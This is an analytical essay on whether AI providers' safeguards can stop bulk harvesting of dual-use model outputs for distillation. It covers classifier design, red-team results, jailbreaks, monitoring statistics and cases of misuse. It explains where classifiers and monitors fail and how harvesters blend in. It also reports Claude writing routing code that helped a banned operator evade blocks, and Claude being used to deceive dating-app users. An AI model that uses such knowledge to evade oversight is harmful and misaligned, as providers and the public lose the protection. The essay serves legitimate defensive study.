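# Whether closed-model safeguards can stop large-scale harvesting of dual-use training data

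## Distillation, dual-use outputs and what a provider can control

The developer of a closed AI model keeps its weights, the numbers that make the model work, on its own servers. Customers use the model through a chat window or an API, which lets their software send it text and receive answers. A customer who saves enough answers can use them to train another model and run it unsupervised on their own machines. Developers try to prevent this, and misuse in general, with trained refusals, filters, usage monitoring, account bans and identity checks. It is hard to say whether these measures can keep someone from collecting enough biology or cybersecurity material to matter, because the collector may never need to send a request that looks dangerous.

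### Teacher and student

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Someone sends the teacher many questions, saves each answer with its question, and adjusts the student's weights until the student tends to produce similar answers. If the training works, the student also improves on questions the teacher was never asked.

Most distillation is unobjectionable. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes companies distilling their flagship models into small, cheap ones, and outsiders doing the same with open models whose licences allow it. A company that distils its own model can also train the smaller one on the original's internal probabilities, whereas an outsider with an API account has only the text. Harvesting means collecting a closed model's outputs in bulk, without permission,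 to train another model. These outputs can include intermediate reasoning steps as well as final answers, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) provides a harmless example using school arithmetic. It tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model scored 0.76% before any extra training and 3.43% after training on questions paired with bare answers. Training on reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer, raised the score to 51.75% with traces from a Gemini model, 53.57% with Claude's and 54.78% with GPT's. The near-zero starting score suggests that the untuned model was partly failing to format its answers as the test required, so probably not all of the gain is new arithmetic ability. The traces helped much less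 on MATH, a harder set of problems, where the model scored 11.25% after training on bare answers and between 12.09% and 16.33% after training on traces.

How much a student model gains therefore varies with the subject and the material. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the gain is also limited in practice by the number of outputs the harvester can obtain and the computing power available for training. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that foreign copies of American models do not reach the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A partial copy could still matter if the capabilities it acquired were in virology or hacking.

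### Why the safeguards stay behind

Refusal training is the only one of a provider's safeguards that is inside the model. It changes the teacher's weights so that it declines certain requests. An output classifier is a separate model or probe that checks an exchange and blocks it if it falls in a forbidden category. It runs on the provider's servers, as do the monitoring and account systems. Collecting the teacher's answers does not copy any of these safeguards. A student could still learn to refuse if the collected material contained refusals, but someone who wants a capable student has little reason to keep them, and without them the student has no examples of declining.

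In February 2026, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, from Claude developer Anthropic, said models copied through distillation were "unlikely to retain" safeguards. By September, the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) said more firmly that safeguards "do not transfer". The earlier wording fits the research better. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) cites 2025 experiments on "subliminal learning", in which a student model picked up hidden traits of its teacher from training data unrelated to them. Some of a teacher's caution might transfer in the same way. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training on another model's answers occasionally made a student safer, with a gain of 25.3% in one pairing, but the student's reasoning got noticeably worse in every pairing tested.

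Even if a student model inherited its teacher's caution, an owner who objected to that caution could remove it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues, who needed only about a hundred examples to strip a model's safeguards. Anyone who holds a student's weights can do the same without the teacher's provider seeing it.

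### Dual-use outputs

A dual-use output is an answer that serves legitimate biology or security work but could also help cause serious harm. Botulinum toxin, for example, treats migraine and muscle spasm in tiny doses, and several states have pursued it as a weapon. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins in the search for painkillers and antidepressants; the atlas also contained starting points for paralytic compounds. The company's biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from obtaining known, potentially catastrophic weapons. Anthropic concedes that it cannot reliably tell what a user intends at this technical level.

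In cybersecurity, an explanation of why a program is vulnerable helps both the engineer repairing it and the intruder breaking in, who are sometimes the same person. Anthropic found that one suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransom, claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies the affiliate was extorting.

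Better labelling will not solve this, because the text of the explanation is the same whoever reads it. Anthropic also claims that a student model can gain dangerous skills from exchanges that contain little about pathogens or exploits.

### From sign-up to answer

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the protections a hypothetical developer might put around an API. Its list is a reasonable guide to the stages a request passes through, though real providers' systems differ in places.

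At sign-up, the provider learns a customer's e-mail address, means of payment and network address. If it verifies identity, a practice also called know-your-customer or KYC, it also sees documents or company records, though these do not establish who will use the account. Clymer and colleagues want this check mainly to stop a person who has lost one account from easily opening another. Anthropic describes a more selective approach, in which its systems can require verification when they detect signs of resale or of access from a country the company does not serve.

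In Clymer and colleagues' design, an input classifier screens each request and rejects those that are plainly harmful. The model answers or refuses the rest. An output classifier then examines the request and the answer together and can block the answer. At this point the provider has the full text of the exchange but knows almost nothing about what it will be used for.

Providers log blocked attempts and generally keep ordinary exchanges for a time. Some customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. A classifier can still block a live request from such a customer, but the provider has no text to review if it becomes suspicious later. Anthropic found that one platform used such an arrangement to hide content. The platform served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic offers no service.

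Usage monitoring checks how one or more accounts behave over time for signs of abuse. It uses volume, timing, payment details, network addresses and any text the provider has kept. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on harvesting by Chinese AI companies. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory recommends watching for, among other signals, new accounts that hit their maximum usage immediately instead of building up to it.

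The hypothetical developer uses sanctions last. It suspends an account, then warns its owner, then bans it, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. A ban ends an account's access but doesn't recover the outputs it has already received.

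After a provider sends an answer, it usually cannot tell whether the customer reads it, publishes it, sells it or trains on it. The customer may also not be the harvester. Anthropic says that services reselling access to Claude often save their users' exchanges without telling them, and that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts it had bought from data vendors. Providers do occasionally find evidence of how answers are used. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline, and Anthropic compared the timing of another campaign with the public product roadmap of MiniMax, the laboratory behind it. Both cases depended on information the harvesters revealed, and a more careful harvester would reveal less.

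### What it would mean to stop a harvester

The strictest standard is containment, under which no useful item gets out. It is the right standard where a handful of answers could do great harm, and Clymer and colleagues admit that their kind of argument is difficult to make in those cases. Distillation matters little in those cases, because someone who can read the crucial answer doesn't need a student model trained on it. For dual-use outputs, containment is nearly contradictory, because the provider wants useful answers to reach vaccine researchers and security engineers, and each one that does violates the standard.

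Scarcity is a less demanding goal, under which some items get out but too few to train on. The known campaigns collected millions of exchanges. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps with tools) from fewer, but it does not say how many. A hundred examples were enough to strip a model's safeguards and so change what it was willing to do, but teaching it biology it does not know should take considerably more. Any threshold would also have to cover everything the harvester has, including what came from other providers, and one company can count only its own share.

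Then there is deterrence, where collection becomes slow or expensive enough that some attackers give up. Clymer and colleagues supply the arithmetic for this. Suppose that someone makes r requests at a rate of Q per day. Against an unguarded model that takes r/Q days. Against a guarded one it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time lost to getting past the safeguards, which the developer estimates by paying a red team, people hired to attack the system, to try. The chance of success after r requests is the same in both cases, but it comes later, and by then some attackers have quit. The expected yearly damage is

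R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts in a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who has invested time t, and f(t) describes how attackers differ in the time they will invest. Safeguards delay the rise of p(t). What the delay is worth depends on f(t): two extra months may be enough to lose a hobbyist and would hardly trouble a state.

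Clymer and colleagues model a novice working towards a single attack, so applying their model unchanged to harvesting would overestimate the safeguards. They assume that requests beyond a fixed daily number bring the attacker no meaningful benefit, whereas each further item gives a harvester more training data. They measure the attacker's effort in time, but a harvester with money can run many accounts in parallel. They also allow the developer a month to repair a failed safeguard, reasoning that a novice may need several months to finish, but a harvester keeps whatever it collected during that month.

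### Who is collecting

Most safeguard evaluations are designed around an individual attacker, the kind that deterrence is most likely to stop. Clymer and colleagues define their novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. That budget probably covers training a small student model, given what fine-tuning costs. It is harder for a novice to collect a large set of good answers through one or two accounts in their own name, and to know the subject well enough to tell which answers are good.

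A criminal or terrorist group also has money, several people and a willingness to use stolen credentials. Anthropic reports that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took AI API keys from their victims' systems and used one for about three weeks. An identity check does little against this, because the key belongs to a real company that would have passed. Technical skill no longer distinguishes the dangerous accounts either. Anthropic concluded from its 832 bans that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate the work. A terrorist group would probably want a few specific answers more than a generally capable student model, and only containment helps against that.

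A well-funded laboratory or a state has its own training hardware and can keep going despite repeated bans. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 that it attributes to Alibaba alone. The laboratories it names mostly sought reasoning, coding and agentic capabilities, which are commercially valuable. Zhipu, the exception, sought cyber capabilities. It gave up on Anthropic's Fable model when the safeguards degraded its results, and turned to models whose safeguards its staff thought weaker. Safeguards can therefore deter even a well-funded attacker, at least from using one model at a time.

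Anthropic found roughly 35 biology research efforts in 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic presents these as people using Claude for their research, which is different from harvesting training data from it. A state that already employs virologists and runs high-containment laboratories may gain less from a student model than an individual who has neither, even though the state is far harder to keep out.

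## What refusals and output classifiers block

Refusals and output classifiers are the first safeguards a harvester meets, and they act on one exchange at a time.

### How a refusal differs from a classifier

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge of viruses or software in its weights. Users can sometimes reach that knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally decline. OpenAI measures this risk by sending its models cybersecurity requests designed to break their refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they are harder than ordinary traffic.

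OpenAI also trained Astra to decline a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This helps only once OpenAI has some reason to flag an account.

A classifier scores each exchange, and the provider's software blocks those that score too high. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the design that Anthropic still uses. The developer writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed, has a language model generate example conversations from the rules, and trains the classifier on those. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and retrain the classifier without retraining the main model.

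The 2025 system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, but it increased compute use by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

Outside testing shows that much can depend on such filters. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the API filters that normally block hazardous biology requests. The model then scored higher on three of SecureBio's measures than any model SecureBio had previously tested.

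### From first check to block

Running a strong classifier over every exchange takes a lot of compute, and most exchanges have nothing to do with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system that uses less compute, which Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first stage is a linear probe. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies these numbers by weights it learned in training and adds them up:

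p(t) = σ(W · ψ(t) + b)

Here ψ(t) contains the activations from all the model's layers at token t, W and b are learned parameters, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. That value estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful, given everything up to that token. One odd word can produce a spike, so the team trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens and uses a running average in operation.

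The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

If the running score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the second stage, which happened to about 5.5% of exchanges in a month of real traffic. The second-stage classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, that the team trained further for this job. It examines the request and the answer together. The older system checked them separately, and red-teamers had found attacks in which neither looked harmful on its own.

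The system then combines the two raw scores:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the combined score passes a second threshold, the system blocks the exchange. It checks the answer as the model produces it, so it can cut the answer off partway through. Out of a million exchanges, the system would escalate about 55,000 and block about 500.

The second stage still uses the probe's output alongside the classifier's because the two make different mistakes. On roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, they let fewer attacks through together than either did alone.

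OpenAI uses a similar two-stage system, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast first check determines whether an exchange concerns biology, and a classifier that uses more compute runs only if it does. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for harmful requests and jailbreaks. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports adding classifiers that work on the model's activations and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it.

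### Setting the threshold

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks the exchange. Lowering this threshold blocks more harmful exchanges but also more legitimate ones, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better classifier can miss fewer harmful exchanges while also blocking fewer legitimate ones.

In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then counted the attacks that got past it. Using two stages makes it easier to balance false refusals against missed attacks. A false alarm from the first-stage probe only uses some extra computing, so its threshold can be low, whereas a false alarm at the second stage denies a user the answer.

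Anthropic was much more cautious with Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, which it launched with almost all biology blocked. The block included what the company calls a safety margin of requests that are very probably benign but close enough to the boundary to worry about. When users asked Fable about their blood tests, a weaker model, Opus 5, might answer instead.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. The update reduced these switches to the weaker model by about 85%, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic attributes the reduction to the classifier getting better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. That may well be right, and it would mean the update did not simply trade safety for convenience. But Anthropic says only that the new classifier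 still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content. It gives no miss rate from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot check whether more of this content now gets through.

### How well the classifiers held

To test robustness, Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight questions about weapons and offered rewards for a single method that would get detailed answers to them. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as the answer from a model with no safeguards. A method that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The team tested four designs with versions of this procedure.

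| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
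| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower cost. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of serving Opus 4, which is low enough to run it on all traffic.

The gain in robustness over the oldest design is less certain than the table makes it look. The final system's rate rests on a single discovered vulnerability. If the system were no better than the oldest design, the red team would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent and equally skilled, which they surely weren't. The four designs also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards over the course of testing. It is reasonable to believe that the new system is stronger, but no one knows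 by how much.

No red-teamer found a method that made the final system answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours in total and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Participants in the paid programme also found no method that worked on every question against the two-stage design without a probe. Experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A well-funded laboratory would resemble those experts more than the people competing for rewards.

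Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38% recorded in 2025. Compared with the 0.073% that the older design refused in the new tests, the drop is about a third. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, correctly or not, during a trial in December 2025. Most of that traffic had nothing to do with biology, so a virologist's chance of being wrongly blocked could be far higher.

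The way the tests count success matters most for harvesting. A method that gets answers to three out of eight questions does not count as a high-risk vulnerability. It may be useless to a novice trying to complete every step of making a weapon, but it gives a harvester three training examples. The published rates therefore show how rarely someone gets answers across the whole subject, but they don't measure how many individual answers get through.

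Attacks that get past classifiers may also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, under two attacks that had worked against the older classifiers. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. A harvester using either would be training a student model on answers that are wrong at least half the time. The gap between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less, which is why the team still considered such attacks a concern.

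OpenAI's 91.5% isn't comparable with Anthropic's rates. It is the share of hostile test requests that Astra refused, whereas Anthropic's rates are the number of successful methods per attempt by people who could keep changing their approach.

Companies sometimes quote a third kind of figure, the rate at which a classifier blocks a known jailbreak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". This is good evidence about that technique but not much evidence about future ones.

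### What the filters are meant to cover

A filter can do its job perfectly and still let through material that a harvester wants, if its designers never meant to block it.

Anthropic says, for example, that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The company says its tests showed that 2025 models such as Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology research, so it aimed its earlier biology filters at novices. It no longer has that assurance about its current models.

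Anthropic responded by widening the filter on Fable 5. Since the August update, the model still hands over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that this leaves Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. A dual-use question that is blocked on one Claude model can therefore be allowed on another.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts the requests that Fable 5 receives into four categories:

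- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual use includes developing exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) and penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems. Security professionals do this work every day. Anthropic intends to block it on Fable until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
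- Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but it blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- Benign use covers debugging, patching, studying logs after an attack and taking malware apart to see how it works. Any block here is probably a mistake.

Anthropic wants to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but will let it find the rest because defenders need to fix them. As competing models improve, this rule covers fewer vulnerabilities. The rule makes sense if the aim is to avoid giving attackers something new, but it also lets a harvester collect a great deal of competent security work.

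Opus 5 has the same cyber safeguards as Fable, except that, according to Anthropic, it will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. It still refuses to look for them in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships.

Where to put these boundaries is partly a question of values, and the companies currently decide it themselves. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that this forces them to make such judgments for all of society without democratic oversight (*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, carried by WDBO).

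### Three cases in biology

Three investigations that Anthropic published in September 2026 show cases where filters worked, where they diverted a user, and where they did not intervene. The investigations involve working scientists, not harvesting campaigns, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

In May 2026 the company's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with every other exchange connected with it. The application proposed gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, which means altering the virus to give it new or stronger properties. Such research could lead to better vaccines, but also to a more dangerous virus. The applicants were civilian researchers, but a military research institute was to host the work.

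Anthropic traced the request to the platform that had been hiding its users' content behind a zero-data-retention contract. It banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the traffic. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its scientists were still reaching Claude through partners with zero-data-retention terms. The operator also changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit later documents from the chikungunya research. The classifier denied the scientists Claude's help with that application, but neither the block nor the bans ended their access to Claude.

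In the second case, a researcher outside the United States was planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers on its stronger models, though price or habit may also have played a part. The company judges that the researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic has an interest in that estimate, but it fits what the company knows of the two models, neither of which can do expert-level biology. A harvester forced to use the same models would be training on outputs with the same limits.

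In the third case, no filter blocked the output. A reseller was passing requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour. It proposed research at a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, shut down the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus. The classifiers allowed the request because the work was dual-use and had this stated aim, although the same knowledge would also help someone trying to preserve or strengthen the virus's defences.

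Fable 5 hands virology requests over to Opus 5, the model that wrote the application, so the customer's request would presumably have reached Opus 5 even if it had gone to Fable first. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 has less knowledge of biology, so its answers reveal less. That is true of any one answer, but it is less reassuring about a large collection of them.

Anthropic concludes from the first two cases that its classifiers robustly guard the subjects they are designed to restrict. The cases are consistent with that but can't establish it, because a company can only report the misuse it noticed, which leaves out any exchange that got past the classifier without raising suspicion.

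### What a harvester loses

The filters stop a harvester from directly collecting the most dangerous material from the best-protected models. Someone who wanted thousands of detailed answers about known biological weapons would need a method that keeps working from one question to the next, and the red-teamers did not find one for Anthropic's final system. A state could put in thirty hours of work for each partial success, but the provider can repair each weakness it discovers, and the answers may be poor in the meantime. Zhipu's decision to give up on Fable's cyber capabilities suggests that even a harvester with real resources can find getting past the filters too much trouble.

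Refusals and output classifiers do much less to block other requests. If a harvester's requests looked like ordinary traffic, Anthropic's weapons filter would stop about 500 in every million. This low rate is intentional, because the filter's designers wanted ordinary users to notice it as little as possible.

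## Why a single request does not reveal harvesting

A more accurate filter would catch few of these ordinary-looking requests, because harvesting depends on what the customer later does with the answer, which the text of the request does not show. A student and a harvester can send the same question about cell membranes, word for word. The provider has to decide whether to answer before the student reads the reply or the harvester adds it to a training set.

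Providers face the same difficulty with other kinds of misuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, a malicious program that sends a fixed prompt to Google's Gemini model and runs the code it gets back to download and launch more malware. Google concedes that the prompt is not malicious on its own. Anthropic found a studio that advertised its dating apps as fully human while using Claude to play thousands of invented people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

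### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence, makes the argument exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a request comes from a harvester, judged before reading it, and the posterior odds are the odds after reading it. The likelihood ratio is how often harvesters send such a request, divided by how often legitimate users do.

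Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider receives a million requests in a day, 1,000 of them from harvesters. The prior odds that a request comes from a harvester are 1 to 999. Suppose also that 2% of harvesters' requests and 2% of everyone else's ask the model to explain a flaw in a piece of code, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The provider receives 20,000 such requests, 20 of them from harvesters. The odds are still 1 to 999, so the provider learns nothing about who sent a request by reading it.

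The provider can still block such requests, but it can't tell from the request alone who is harvesting. On average, it will therefore block the same share of legitimate requests as of harvesters' requests. To stop half of the harvest, it would have to refuse about half of the engineers who asked the same thing.

Even when the text of a request doesn't reveal who is asking, it may be excellent evidence about something else, such as whether the answer would help someone build a weapon. Developers train their classifiers to detect that kind of risk, and a classifier can be very good at this but useless for finding harvesters.

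Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, proves a version of the argument for groups of accounts. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, a group of ordinary users sends requests with the same statistical pattern as a harvesting campaign. Any test that wrongly flags at most a share α of the weeks without a campaign can catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. If the lookalikes appear in half of all weeks and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of them, it will catch the campaign no more than 2% of the time. The limit disappears if lookalikes are rarer than the false alarms the provider accepts. A provider therefore needs to know how often its legitimate users behave like harvesters, which it can measure only on its own traffic.

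### What a weak clue is worth

In practice, harvesters' requests probably never match other users' requests exactly. Suppose a stiff, textbook-like style appears in 6% of harvesters' requests and 2% of everyone else's. The likelihood ratio is now 3, and the posterior odds rise to 3 to 999, so about one in 334 stiffly worded requests comes from a harvester. If the provider blocked them all, it would stop 60 of the harvesters' 1,000 requests, along with 19,980 legitimate ones.

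A clue too weak to act on once can still add up. Khilar draws on a classical result about tests that collect evidence as it arrives. On average, the best such test needs about

ln(1/α) / D

observations to detect a persistent difference, where D measures how far the harvester's behaviour departs from the ordinary. Khilar applies the formula to weeks of traffic, but it works for single requests too. For the stiff style, D is 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.02) + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.98), or about 0.027. A provider willing to flag 1% of legitimate accounts by mistake would need about 170 requests from one account.

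An account may never send 170 requests. Anthropic caught Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, sending almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. That is about 56 requests per account, and at that pace an account would take a month to send 170. A provider could gather enough evidence sooner by pooling it across accounts, if it knew which accounts belonged together.

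The calculation also assumes that each request is independent evidence, which is often wrong. If a legitimate company's software inserts the same stiff wording into every request, the clue will appear every time. The hundredth request then adds no evidence beyond the first, and a provider that multiplied the ratios together would wrongly become certain that the company was harvesting data.

### Answers with a legitimate reader

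Judging requests by content fails in two ways. Some answers could contribute to serious harm, but people also request them for legitimate reasons. Others are harmless individually and matter only when someone collects a great many of them.

Toxin research shows how hard the dual-use problem is. The researcher who built an atlas of venom toxins with Claude later developed software that generated new toxin designs and optimised their properties. The stated aim was therapeutic, and the work was part of a state-supported programme. The paralytic compounds in the atlas derive from toxins whose export the Australia Group restricts. Its member states coordinate controls on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. The researchers cited papers on the dual-use nature of protein design, which is consistent with either careful science or an attempt to look careful.

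In another case Anthropic investigated, a researcher used Claude to redesign a range of toxins by computer for a national research programme, again with mostly therapeutic aims. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus that the World Health Organization lists as a priority for epidemic research. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the identities of these agents vague.

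The request for vagueness is the closest thing to a warning sign in either case, but scientists have innocent reasons to be vague, such as protecting unpublished results. It also came up in the progress reports, and someone asking only the technical questions would have had no reason to include it.

As with the atlas, the biology classifier let most of this work through. Anthropic banned both researchers' accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from regions it does not serve. It could establish where they were, but not what they meant to do with the toxins.

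A classifier can allow more benign requests and block more harmful ones wherever the two are worded differently, as Fable 5's retrained biology filter may have done. Anthropic's conclusion that in highly technical dual-use areas a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" is therefore too strong as a general statement, but it holds for the remaining requests, which a drug developer and a weapons programme would write the same way. Anthropic is arguing against relying on classifiers alone, and thinks the most advanced biological capabilities should go only to vetted users.

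Asking people what they are working on would not settle the matter either, because they may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal, so even honest answers about their intentions could have been misleading.

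Anthropic does not suggest that either toxin researcher was collecting training data, but a harvester could have sent the same technical questions. A harvester would have left even less to investigate, because harvesting needs no laboratory, grant or progress reports.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a cybersecurity request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", that an engineer or an intruder might write. The word "my" does little to distinguish them, since a model usually can't check who owns the code it is given. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered good-faith security work because of this ambiguity.

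A user's claimed profession is not reliable evidence either. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that APT31, a hacking group based in China, told Gemini it was a security researcher trying out a testing tool, then used Gemini to plan tests against specific targets in the United States. Real security researchers introduce themselves the same way, and some have clients in the United States.

### Harmless answers in bulk

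Much of what harvesters collect, unlike a dual-use answer, contains nothing worrying in the text itself. In February 2026 Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that it had seen harvesters use repeatedly. In it, the harvester tells Claude to act as "an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and to provide insights based on real data, with the full reasoning behind them. A consultancy, a hospital or a football club might write the same instruction, and nobody would want a filter to block the answer.

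Repetition exposed the harvesting. Variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. Anthropic lists three hallmarks of a distillation attack: huge volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training a model. A single request can show only the third, and paying customers also want the model's most valuable skills.

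*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes the same problem in detecting attempts to copy a model through an API. Published copying methods draw their queries from encyclopaedia-style text, reading-comprehension exercises and medical questions, and a single such query often looks benign. The paper's detector therefore compares the overall mix of topics in batches of 1,500 queries with the mix in past legitimate traffic. It detected campaigns built on templates or confined to one specialist field more easily than those that used general encyclopaedia text.

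A provider worried about dual-use answers can block a whole subject and accept the drawbacks, as Anthropic did with most of biology on Fable 5. It cannot do this for data analysis, because refusing everyone who asks for it would mean closing much of the business. Misuse is also harder to stop when a user splits it into innocent-looking parts. Anthropic reports that its safeguards handled such requests less consistently than openly malicious ones.

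The two failures also call for different information. Knowing who is asking and where they work helps in judging a question about toxins. For the data-analyst prompt, it is more useful to know how many similar requests have arrived and from which accounts. Checking the customer's identity would help less, because a genuine company can save its answers and train on them. If harmless answers can improve a student model's dangerous skills, as Anthropic claims, a harvester may not need the more closely guarded dual-use answers.

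### Requests that carry a mark

Harvesters sometimes send requests that ordinary users rarely would, which is the best reason to think that reading single requests might reveal some harvesting. According to the Frontier Model Forum, harvesters typically ask a model to write out its reasoning, to criticise and improve reasoning that they supply, or to explain in detail how it grades another model's answers. Anthropic saw DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, ask Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a list of criteria.

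A single request can be strong evidence of harvesting if it contains a mark that is rare enough in other requests. In the earlier example, an invented provider receives 1,000 harvesting requests in a million. If a particular instruction appears in 20% of those and in one in 100,000 of the rest, the likelihood ratio is 20,000. About 210 requests would contain the instruction, and 200 of them would come from harvesters, so the provider could block them all and wrongly block only about 10 of the 999,000 other requests.

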